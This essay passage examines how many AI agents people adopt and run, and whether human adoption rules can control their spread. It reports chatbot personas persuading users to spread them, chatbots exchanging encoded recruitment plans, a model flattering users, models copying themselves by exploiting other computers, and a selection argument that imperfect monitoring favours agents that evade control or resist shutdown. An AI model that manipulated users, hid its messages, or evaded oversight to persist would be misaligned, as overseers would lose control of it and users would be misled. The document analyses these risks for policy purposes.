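| Active agents in the busiest week (De Marzo and colleagues) | about 124,000 | 7 |

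The eight-month figure is probably still too high, because more owners will have joined after Wiz looked at the database. The number of agents active each week also fell by more than a factor of ten after the launch, while Moltbook's own count of registrations rose past 2.8 million, so registrations were a misleading measure of the active population.

Seven or eleven agents per owner is only an average, and nobody has published the distribution. Most owners may have had one agent while a few had thousands. Moltbook had a rule of one agent per human, but The Decoder reports that researchers who tested the site found the rule trivial to get around.

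### Whether the agents acted alone

Some of the activity on Moltbook came from people who directed their agents or posted in their agents' names. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate this activity from what agents did unprompted. OpenClaw agents check the site on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would disrupt the pattern. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. A value of 0.3 means very regular posting, and a value of 2 means the gaps vary widely.

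Li had two weeks of data on 55,932 agents, of which 9,838 had posted at least five times. Of those 9,838, 15.3% had a coefficient below 0.5, and Li classed them as autonomous. Another 54.8% had a coefficient above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. The remaining 29.9% fell in between.

After the security breach, Moltbook shut down for 44 hours and reset every agent's credentials, so owners had to log their agents back in. This provided a test because owners who were actively steering their agents should have noticed first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

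This supports Li's method, but the classification is still rough. An agent could post irregularly because its server was unreliable, and a person could schedule promotional posts at regular intervals. Li also compared the timing with what the agents wrote and with their owners' profiles, and found no significant association with either. Li interprets this as evidence that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement, but it also means that neither the posts' content nor the owners' profiles corroborate the classification by timing.

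The agents Li calls "autonomous" had still been adopted, since somebody installed and registered them before leaving them to run. Of these agents, 75.4% disappeared from the later data. Activity on Moltbook was falling anyway, so the reset can't explain all of the disappearances. Still, the result suggests that requiring owners to renew their approval from time to time could remove many unattended agents, which a single decision at installation can't do.

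### Fleets under one owner

Individuals on Moltbook had reasons to inflate their numbers. OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem is a better example of one adopter running very many agents, because all of them were doing work that OpenAI wanted. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. A related problem, on fluids without viscosity, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

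During the effort, OpenAI's staff also moved agents from other problems to this one, passed useful results between groups, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model when it became available. These decisions applied to groups of agents or to the whole effort. Approving the 10,000 agents individually, at ten seconds each, would have taken nearly 28 hours.

Cost was not much of an obstacle for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company's executives put it in the "millions of dollars". The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, which Willison prices at $15 million at public rates for GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of those tokens, which comes to $6.5 million at the same rate, or roughly $650 for each of 10,000 agents.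 A person paying those prices would hesitate to start a hundred agents, but a large company can afford to start 10,000 in response to a rumour.

The number of agents per decision will probably rise for ordinary users too. Crawley and Tanaka point out that developers are now training some models explicitly to delegate work to subagents. A user who asks such a model for one report may get a dozen agents without choosing to. A cap using Crawley and Tanaka's counting rule would treat those agents as one unit and so would not restrict them. To limit how much agent activity one person can start, a cap would have to count subagents separately or limit the computing power they use.

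### When a cap per adopter matters more

The effect of a cap on agents per person depends on how unevenly agents are distributed. Suppose a million people adopt agents, and 990,000 run one each while 10,000 run a thousand each. The total is about 11 million. A stricter adoption step that turned away half of each group would reduce it to 5.5 million. A cap of ten agents per person would reduce it to 1.1 million without affecting the 99% of adopters who run only one. If everybody ran one or two agents instead, the cap would do nothing, but the stricter adoption step would still halve the total.

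Moltbook gives some reason to expect that the number of agents per person will be uneven. Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments on the site, a share that fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. These figures measure activity rather than the number of agents, but they show how much a platform can achieve by acting on very few accounts.

Once adopting an agent is easy and most people who want one have one, the total number of agents grows mainly through copies per adopter, so a cap on those copies matters more than requiring human adoption. The cap also matters more when the danger comes from large groups of cooperating agents, since a single adopter can assemble such a group. Requiring adoption matters more when one agent can do serious harm by itself, as an OpenClaw agent with access to someone's e-mail and files might.

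Any cap has to apply to people or organisations rather than accounts, or it will fail as Moltbook's rule did. It would also have to allow projects like OpenAI's, where a fixed limit of even a thousand agents would have ruled out the method that worked. One way to do this is to require a new approval each time a fleet grows tenfold. Going from one agent to 10,000 would then take four further approvals, few enough for a person to consider each one properly.

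## When people are tricked or persuaded into adopting

Asking people to approve each tenfold increase in a fleet helps only if they understand what they are approving. The argument's fourth premise is that each adoption decision is real and informed. More than 25 years of evidence from computer security shows how this premise can fail, and chatbots have recently provided evidence of a stranger kind.

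### What valid consent requires

A person validly consents to running software when she knows what will run, can refuse it, and can withdraw her consent later. She doesn't have to read the code, but she should know roughly what the program does, what it can access on her computer, who controls it, and whether it can start other copies. She can refuse if she would lose little besides the program by saying no, so an employee whose boss insists can't. Withdrawing consent should stop the program and anything it has started on her behalf.

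Letting people withdraw is probably the hardest condition for agents to meet. For example, if the woman whose second agent started a third without telling her changes her mind, she can shut down the two agents she knows about, but the third will keep running.

Invalid approvals still count towards a numerical limit, but the limit is much looser because people open a message from a friend faster than they decide whether to adopt a program.

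### E-mail worms that needed a click

Melissa was a virus that spread in Word documents attached to e-mails. When a recipient opened the document and let the virus run, it generally e-mailed itself to up to 50 addresses from the recipient's address book. GAO's *Information Security* (1999), testimony by the US Congress's audit office, dates the first confirmed reports to Friday 26 March 1999. By Monday, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers at more than 300 organisations. The security news site HSToday reports that the virus disrupted about one million e-mail accounts and that experts had mostly contained it within a few days.

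A person had to act at every step, and it hardly mattered. If 95% of recipients left the document alone, each infected computer would still lead to 2.5 more, and a reproduction number of 2.5 is well above the threshold for growth. (In reality some recipients used other software or already had the virus, which lowers the number. An address that stood for a whole mailing list raises it.)

ILOVEYOU, which surfaced in Asia on 4 May 2000, spread faster than Melissa. Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, reports that by 6 p.m. that day a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University had received reports of more than 420,000 affected internet hosts. The worm arrived during the working week and sent itself to everyone in the victim's address books, whereas Melissa had stopped at 50. The Veterans Health Administration received 7 million ILOVEYOU messages, compared with 750,000 during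 the Melissa outbreak. Estimates of the worldwide damage ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion, and Brock declined to endorse any of them.

The people who opened these attachments had decided to read something, but they hadn't agreed to mail anything to their colleagues. They could have refused to open them, and Word could even warn them before it ran the kind of embedded program that carried Melissa. They could clean their own computers afterwards, but the messages had already been sent.

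At the Departments of Justice and Commerce, many ILOVEYOU messages arrived but few people ran the attachment, because staff were suspicious of unexpected e-mail. GAO cites media reports that organisations which had trained and warned their employees fared much better against Melissa than others.

Warnings help only if they arrive before people click, though. The federal centre responsible for warnings heard about ILOVEYOU at 5:45 a.m. and posted its first public alert at 11 a.m. Of the 20 agencies that Brock's office contacted, 12 first learned of the worm from their own users. Only seven escaped widespread infection, largely because they used e-mail software other than Microsoft Outlook. Their choice of software seems to have protected more of them than their employees' judgement did. Even a worm that needs a person at every step can spread faster than official warnings, and worms that need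 no human action can be faster still.

### Paid and bundled installation

Melissa spread by exploiting people's trust in their contacts. Other programs have spread because somebody paid for each installation.

Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, infiltrated four criminal services that clients paid to install programs on other people's computers. The services paid affiliates to carry out the installations, at $100 to $180 per thousand in the most sought-after countries, such as the United States and Britain, and less than $10 per thousand in the cheapest. The researchers collected more than a million of the clients' program files and found that 12 of the world's 20 most common malware families were spread through such services. Typically, the computers' owners either hadn't agreed to install anything or had agreed to install something else.

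A commercial version of this trade asks people for consent. A developer pays a network to offer its program to people while they install a more popular one. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, 2016) tracked four of the largest networks. Developers paid between $0.10 and $1.50 per installation. The main buyers made programs that inserted advertisements into web pages, changed browser settings, or frightened people into paying for a fix. Using Google's data, the researchers estimated that these networks caused over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Not every attempt ends in an installation, because the browser may block the download or the person may back out.

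An offer screen would satisfy a badly written adoption requirement because a person saw it and clicked, even though she was trying to install something else. The network earned money only if she accepted, so it had a reason to make refusing awkward.

At the commercial rates, a million careless clicks would cost between $100,000 and $1.5 million. Those rates are a decade old and apply to much simpler programs. But the Navier–Stokes work cost roughly $650 per agent at public prices, so finding an adopter would add little to the cost of an agent doing substantial work. A strict requirement might raise the price, because companies that now start copies freely would need somebody to agree to each one. A regulator could reduce the incentive by forbidding payment per adoption, but that would not affect the criminal services.

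### Add-ons to an agent already adopted

Someone can also knowingly adopt an agent and then lose control of what it does. This can happen to OpenClaw users who install add-ons from the ClawHub registry. In early February 2026, Koi Security published *ClawHavoc*, an audit of the 2,857 add-ons it found there. Koi classed 341 (12%) as malicious and traced 335 of those to a single campaign that led users to install software for stealing passwords and other data. Koi counted listings, so these figures don't show how many people were tricked.

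The victims had chosen both OpenClaw and an add-on. Their decision to adopt the agent may have been sound, but it was out of date once the add-on was in place. If a program that gets three new versions a week asked for fresh consent at every change, people would stop reading the requests. It would be more practical to ask again only when an agent gains a new power, such as access to passwords or the ability to start other agents. The system would have to detect that change itself, since someone who writes a malicious add-on is unlikely to describe it honestly.

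### Personas that people carry

Each of these programs had a person behind it who wanted it to spread. Since 2025, people have also been spreading chatbot personas, the characters a model plays in conversation, and the chatbot often seems to have suggested it.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) gives the fullest account. Lopez searched Reddit and a few other websites by hand, without using AI to find or record cases, and went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts. She found that many accounts followed a similar course from early April 2025. A user reported that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a conscious being and began posting on its behalf. The user's earlier interests faded from the account, and soon the chatbot was writing most of the posts. Lopez calls these chatbot characters "Spiral Personas" because their texts repeatedly use spirals as a quasi-religious symbol. The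 vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time.

Two kinds of text help these personas reappear. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out this kind of persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on the newer GPT-5, and about half worked. A "spore" is a collection of information that defines one particular persona so that it can continue in a new chat or on a different company's model. Most users kept their spores to themselves, but some published them widely.

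Lopez's later CivAI article, *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), reports that the personas went on to start a project in about 30% of cases. At the chatbot's suggestion, users spread seeds, built websites, wrote manifestos or campaigned for AI rights.

Some users can't have known what they were passing on. In one case, two users copied messages back and forth between their chatbots, and the messages switched to an encoding that people can't read without converting it. Lopez converted the messages and found that one set out a posting schedule and a list of roles for new recruits.

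Most of these personas are not copies by the definition used here, because they can't act on their own. But a spore contains much the same things as an OpenClaw agent's files, and the persona would be able to act if it ran on that kind of software.

The cases are also self-selected. Lopez searched for people who posted about awakened chatbots, so her 30% is a share of the cases she found and doesn't show how often this happens to ordinary users. Even 2,000 affected accounts would be about one in 95,000 of the 190 million daily users she gives for ChatGPT, although people who never posted would add to that.

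It isn't clear how much spreading there was, either. CivAI reports that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously, and that GPT-4o took up these themes without a seed. A commenter on Lopez's first essay suggested that a seed might carry very little information and just trigger a tendency the model already has. If so, the number of new personas would depend mainly on how many people used GPT-4o, and very little on how many personas already existed. In the earlier equation's terms, the personas would be a leak with a low reproduction number, and replacing the model would mostly end the problem.

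About half the accounts Lopez was tracking have stopped posting this material since 7 August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. This fits the idea of a leak only loosely, because OpenAI brought the model back for paying users within days and people lose interest in things anyway.

### What a persona intends and what makes it spread

Lopez compares the more harmful personas to parasites, which exploit a host without needing to intend it. The comparison separates what a persona wants, if it wants anything, from what makes the underlying pattern spread. On this view the thing that reproduces is a pattern of text and ideas that brings out similar personas in one chat after another, and any single persona is only a symptom of it. If some versions of the pattern lead users to post more than others do, those versions will become more common, whatever the personas say about themselves. (Researchers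 disagree about whether selection of this kind shapes AI systems to any important degree.)

A persona can therefore express only goodwill and still belong to a pattern that spreads by taking up much of someone's life. In the encoded conversation, for example, the chatbots that exchanged a recruitment plan had also agreed to rule out violence and coercion. A user can learn little about the effects of spreading a persona from how kind it seems.

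Asking the chatbot about its claims doesn't help much. CivAI quotes a user who believed for six months that a ChatGPT persona might be conscious, until a newer model from another company challenged the persona's claims. When confronted, ChatGPT replied that it had only been trying to please. Lopez thinks this reply was probably also an attempt to please.

The commenter nostalgebraist objected that Lopez's first essay describes people as carriers and leaves out what they believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble has an ordinary, even generous, reason to post on its behalf. Describing Christianity as an unusual text that infects people would similarly leave out that Christians think it is true. Lopez replied that a person's willingness doesn't settle whether the persona is harming them. She added that many users seemed to act partly from an inflated sense of their own importance,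 which the chatbot had encouraged. Other commenters suspected that the users already felt this way before they talked to the chatbot.

Nostalgebraist's point seems right about consent. People often make choices based on mistaken beliefs, and a regulator who cancelled every adoption that rested on a doubtful view of machine consciousness would be judging people's convictions. Lopez herself considers many of the relationships benign, and reports outcomes ranging from preventing a suicide to causing one. It is safer to ask only whether the person knew what would run and could stop it.

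That test still leaves some bad cases. One commenter had heard about the personas and set out to study them. He then spent April to late June 2025 in what he called an altered mental state, hardly sleeping and believing that the AI was connected directly to his brain. A clearer consent screen would not have helped him much. This is one person's self-report, but it suggests that knowing about the risk in advance isn't always enough.

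### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o's users have also tried to stop its developer from withdrawing it. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) says some paying users had wanted more time to move their work over and preferred the older model's warmth. The same announcement set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026, which OpenAI kept to. Its stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be around 190,000 people on Lopez's figure for daily users.

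Critics of the campaign attribute it to attachment that the product itself created. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost relationship rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee who found that many of the messages asking him to bring GPT-4o back were "clearly written by 4o". Lopez at first thought the model had gained such devoted defenders by luck, but is now less sure.

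People who relied on GPT-4o for writing would naturally have used it to write their complaints, so a message in its style doesn't show that GPT-4o proposed sending it.

Users' public posts suggest mixed motives. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users were also angry that they had been given no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people perform for an audience on social media.

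Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers a longer period and includes 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to the end of March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two headings. Wu used a small model from the GPT-4o family to sort the posts, and has so far checked how it classified reasons against only one human coder on a sample of 200 posts, so the percentages are provisional.

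Most of these people seem to meet the conditions for valid consent reasonably well. They knew which model they were using, they could have left, and they could say why they stayed. GPT-4o's agreeable manner may have produced some of the loyalty, but people also grow attached to games, newspapers and football clubs that are designed to keep them coming back. Treating the whole campaign as manipulation would ignore the users who simply found the model useful.

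OpenAI fell short on one point. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, and it may have been a good one. But users who had chosen GPT-4o could no longer be certain that it was answering. An adoption requirement would have to specify whether a provider may make such substitutions without asking the user again.

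Releasing GPT-4o's weights was the demand with the largest consequences for the spread of AI, and it was among the least popular. By October 2026 the main petition to keep the model available had 23,930 signatures, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign. A separate petition asking OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research had 472. In Wu's data, only 3.5% of the posts that made a demand called for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group also asked for the weights, or at least a promise not to delete them.

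OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so it can still withdraw the model from everyone who adopted it. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that outside developers, who kept access after February, will lose it on 14 January 2027. If OpenAI had granted the smaller petition, anyone with suitable hardware could have kept running the model after that date.

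## Whether controlling reproduction tames AI or selects for escape

An adoption requirement affects which agents spread as well as how many. GPT-4o's users got OpenAI to restore a model they liked, and anyone who picks Hermes Agent over OpenClaw helps one design spread rather than the other. Over many rounds of copying, such choices could change what agents are like. Since 2023 a small group of philosophers, biologists and AI researchers has argued about how. Some expect human control over copying to keep AI docile, as control over breeding did with dogs. Others expect it to favour whichever agents are best at evading it.

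### How selection could apply to agents

Natural selection can act on anything that multiplies or that people copy, under three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Members of the population must differ (variation), new members must resemble the ones they came from (inheritance), and some variants must leave more successors than others because of how they differ (unequal success). Selection doesn't require DNA or exact copying.

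Agents can meet all three conditions. Suppose a thousand people run OpenClaw agents with slightly different agent files. When they see a good agent, they copy its files and change a line or two. If they copy one variant 10% more often than the rest each round, it will grow from 1% of the population to half in about 48 rounds. That takes 48 years if a round lasts a year, and two days if it lasts an hour.

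Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicted that selection would produce selfish AI, because competition among companies and among militaries will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection usually favours selfishness. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it, as when a cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

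Several of the traits that Hendrycks expects to spread affect which agents people choose to adopt or keep. An agent can win users by being useful or by only seeming useful. An agent that is awkward to switch off will tend to outlast one that its owner can easily remove. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it may earn its owner more money. These traits could therefore spread even if every copy had a willing adopter.

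People could refuse to adopt selfish agents, which would be artificial selection. Hendrycks replies in an appendix that buyers and developers mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, and that those who insist on safer agents fall behind those who don't. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development counts as natural selection, even though people make the decisions.

Hendrycks's historical evidence is that developers switched from programs whose rules engineers could inspect, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks because the networks performed better, even though nobody fully understands them. This shows that people will give up some control for better performance, but not that AI systems became more selfish as a result.

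### Dogs, house cats and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on who or what does the selecting, which the conditions don't specify. Selfishness tends to spread when nobody is choosing, but when breeders choose, the result depends on what they want. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

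Boudry and Friederich treat a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Today's AI meets that test because people decide which systems to release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Animals that escape and start choosing their own mates have "gone feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI that did the equivalent could be a grave danger. They also warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI for lethality while controlling every copy.

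An adoption requirement lets people accept or refuse each new copy of an agent, but it doesn't let them choose the parents, as a breeder does. House cats suggest that adoption alone doesn't fully domesticate a species. Most pet cats live with somebody who decided to take them in, yet biologists often regard the species as incompletely domesticated because the overwhelming majority of cats choose their own mates.

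If no kitten could survive without a home, people's preferences would shape the next generation of cats. But strays survive and breed with pets, so traits that help a cat live without anyone's approval can spread too. A loosely enforced adoption rule would put agents in a similar position. Suppose an owner has to approve the first agent, but nobody checks the agents it starts. The owner chose the first agent because it was useful, but the number of unadopted successors depends on how well they keep running unnoticed.

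The proportion of agents with owners is therefore a poor measure of whether a population is going feral. How long lines of unadopted copies last matters more, because selection needs many generations to change a population much. At a reproduction number of 0.8, no more than 11% of lines survive for ten generations, which leaves little time for evasive traits to build up. If the number is above 1, some lines may last indefinitely.

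A stray cat can't do much harm, so cats show how partial control works but not how dangerous it would be with agents.

### Control that works most of the time

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published a much less reassuring account in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which whatever spreads best becomes common. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction, but Müller and colleagues think AI may soon move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem one.

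Part of their evidence about ecosystems comes from Tierra, a software simulation that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. In their account, as described in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, small programs copied themselves inside Tierra and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved that saved effort by using their neighbours' copying instructions. The hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed. Ray had designed none of this behaviour, and the programs had no intelligence.

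Müller and colleagues also worry about control that mostly works. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control of reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. Antibiotics similarly kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

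The earlier model of unadopted copies shows how this could happen with agents. Suppose there are 1,000 unadopted copies and no further leaks. Monitoring holds 990 of them to a reproduction number of 0.8, but the other 10 are better at avoiding notice and have a reproduction number of 1.1. After 17 generations the total has fallen to about 73, so the monitoring appears to be working. But more than two-thirds of the remaining copies are the evasive kind, and by generation 49 the total is back above 1,000. The total recovers because the mix of copies has changed, even though neither kind has changed its behaviour. Cadotte proves that a change in the mix can be enough to push a population's average rate of unauthorised copying over a safety limit.

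If the evasive kind instead has a reproduction number of 0.95, it still comes to make up nearly all the survivors, but by generation 50 there is less than one copy left on average. So selection for escape doesn't guarantee that anything escapes. The control can be imperfect as long as it keeps the reproduction number below 1 for every variant that arises, including variants nobody has tested. Smallpox died out even though vaccination never reached everyone.

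How demanding this is depends on how many variants arise, and agents may produce useful ones faster than bacteria do. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), by the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, explains that an AI system might predict which abilities it needs to survive and look for existing code that provides them. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated species.

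Boudry and Friederich take such borrowing between lineages as a sign that AI evolution is less Darwinian than biological evolution, because it mixes lines of descent. But borrowing hasn't prevented bacteria from evolving resistance, so Müller and colleagues seem to be right on this point. Add-ons from the ClawHub registry already give the same new ability to agents that share no recent ancestor.

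Müller and colleagues have less support for their claim about intelligence. Breeding cows for more milk and maize for bigger ears made neither harder to manage, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which Müller and colleagues expect to make it better at deceiving people and escaping control. Biology has no close precedent for this, because humans have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, as The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) points out. Müller and colleagues also cite the rabies virus, which alters mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread. Since the virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence, it isn't evidence that manipulation increases with intelligence.

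Müller and colleagues conclude that humans must keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. Their proposals include human approval before a system is deployed or hosts itself, and reviews of modified models and of where the modifications came from. An adoption requirement would provide human approval but not central control, because millions of people would give that approval separately.

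In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues had already proposed that new robots should come only from one or a few reproduction centres. A centre could count the robots, limit how many it made in a day, test each one before release, and stop production with a kill switch. Central control is easier to imagine for robots than for software, because a robot needs parts and an assembly line, while an agent may need only 50 kilobytes of text and an account.

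Eiben and colleagues expected even robots to evolve ways around the controls. They considered reproduction outside the centre very unlikely, and thought it more realistic that robots would stop sharing the data that let people monitor them. Robots might also evolve big eyes or endearing sounds that make people let them reproduce or unwilling to press the kill switch. People would then still make these decisions, but the decisions would no longer protect anyone.

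### The exchange in 2026

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* replies to the *PNAS* paper, and the journal published a condensed version of the reply as a commentary in July. Müller and colleagues had argued that open-weight models have too many selectors for the comparison with breeding to hold. Boudry replies that domestication usually involved many selectors too. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central programme, and dogs became more varied because breeders wanted different things. Having many selectors could therefore make AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type.

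Boudry also notes that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison with agents is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can run commands and send messages.

If some AI did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which has gone on for decades without catastrophe. But Boudry and Friederich's paper classifies most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because they copy themselves without varying. The history of viruses is therefore limited evidence about agents that do vary.

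Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective prevention when harm could be serious or irreversible. They add that even developers who breed AI carefully could miss a rare but catastrophic failure, because they can judge a very complex system only by its behavior. They point out that language models have already copied themselves in experiments, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They don't attribute this copying to evolution, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

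Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. But Boudry allows that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe might justify an exception. Judging AI systems by their behaviour resembles dog breeding, which people did for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But misjudging a model is more serious than misjudging one puppy, because every copy of the model has the same flaw.

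The rejoinder also denies that today's models deceive people in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more offspring if the patterns work, but Boudry argues that a deployed model's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. GPT-4o makes this harder to accept, because users' attachment to the agreeable model helped it stay in ChatGPT for another six months.

Boudry and the *PNAS* paper agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks somebody will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose. Neither side thinks breeding docility into adopted agents would keep unadopted ones safe indefinitely. They disagree about how soon self-replicating agents could become a serious danger and how bad it would be.

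A ban of this kind needs a test for which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can create new instances by itself
- whether its instructions, memories or tools persist in later versions
- whether something changes them, such as the system rewriting its own files
- whether some versions do better than others, for example by earning more or avoiding shutdown
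- whether the system can act on its surroundings through a browser, a cloud account or similar access.

An OpenClaw agent can plausibly have all five properties. Its memory persists in agent files that it can edit, it can use a computer, and people copy the agents they like. Whether it can start new instances depends on what its owner and the hosting company permit. A strict adoption requirement would remove that ability.

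Rana and Singh also want developers to record each agent's descent and to make agents they can revoke. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they list are prohibitions, such as no unsupervised self-deployment. They don't say how many unapproved copies, or what reproduction number, should trigger action. A regulator could adopt their prohibitions now, but would still need such figures to judge whether a breach was growing.

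### What millions of adopters would select for

If every copy needed an adopter, users would be the breeders, and they do select for usefulness. *Darwin's LLMs*, by bturtel, gives the example of the hosting site Hugging Face, where the most popular language models have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. Developers choose among them by size, speed, capabilities and test results. Users also left OpenClaw when it became expensive, which is a sensible reason to select against it.

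People may also adopt an AI because they find it appealing or have grown attached to it. Hendrycks expects people to grow attached to AI that is charming or funny, or that imitates a dead relative, and to be outraged at suggestions to destroy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, describes a similar process in media, where companies refine the formats that hold people's attention and drop the others. The persona cases suggest that some users will do the copying themselves.

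Boudry thinks calling such traits selfish adds nothing. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding more cocker spaniels, but it is simpler to say that people like floppy ears. That seems right as a point about words, but humans can control reproduction and still get a harmful result. Breeders kept producing pugs and bulldogs because people like their flat faces, even though many of these dogs struggle to breathe. With an AI companion, the harm could fall on the adopter.

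An individual user also sees much less than a developer. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 100,000, a person who has a thousand conversations with it has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. A developer with records of 100 million conversations could find about a thousand cases. Users can therefore select for pleasantness, which they notice at once, but not against faults they never see.

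Developers have worse incentives than users in some respects, because they may earn more from a product that people find hard to leave. They can also overrule their users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, unless the model's weights are public. But users sometimes push against safety. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reports complaints that some models had become so cautious that they were boring.

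Boudry's point about diverse breeders applies only where people want different things. Dogs differ enormously in size and shape, but nearly all breeds get on with humans because nearly all owners wanted that. Millions of adopters would probably produce agents that have very different skills but are all good at getting people to like them. That would make people slower to refuse a copy or shut one down, though it isn't the power-seeking that Hendrycks fears. An adoption rule could reduce this effect by letting someone other than the user, who may be attached to the agent, revoke it if it fails a safety test.

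### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Breeders can produce docile animals, but incomplete pest control can produce resistant pests. Applying the pest example to AI requires assuming that agents will pass on useful differences through many generations without human intervention. Tierra shows that software can do this inside a simulation. Nobody has yet shown that language-model agents can do it outside one, and a single successful self-copy doesn't amount to evolution.

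Boudry points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less lethal, but a parasite can kill a large part of a host population without wiping it out.

Records of which agents were copied from which would provide the most direct evidence. They would support Hendrycks, and Müller and colleagues, if they showed that agents that are evasive or hard to switch off became more common over several generations even though no developer had selected for those traits. The claim about intelligence would gain support if more capable models escaped the same safeguards more often.

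Boudry and Friederich's view would gain support if models deceived people and resisted shutdown less as they became more capable. Boudry cites the analyst Will Rinehart's argument that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people want. This is some evidence for domestication, but developers select models partly on such tests, so a model that had only become better at hiding bad behaviour would also score well. Tests that developers had never used in training or selection would be more convincing.

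Researchers could test which traits adopters favor by offering people equally capable agents, some warmer or harder to cancel than others, and recording which ones they keep and copy over several rounds. If people continued to choose the hard-to-cancel agents after learning how hard they were to cancel, it would be difficult to argue that adopters would breed AI for docility.

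## Linking accounts and agents to real people

People can influence which agents spread only if people do the adopting. If online services check for a person at all, they usually do so when somebody opens an account. But one person can open many accounts and may know little about what the agents using them do.

### What a check can establish

A check on a new account could try to establish whether a human is present, whether she already has an account, who she is, or whether she will answer for what her agent does. A service can establish one of these without the others. It may know a customer's legal name and still let her open fifty accounts, or limit her to one account without learning her name.

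Only a uniqueness requirement limits how many times one person can adopt. Requiring people to be present slows them down, and identifying them lets investigators find them afterwards. People who are held responsible for their agents have a reason to run fewer of them or watch them more closely.

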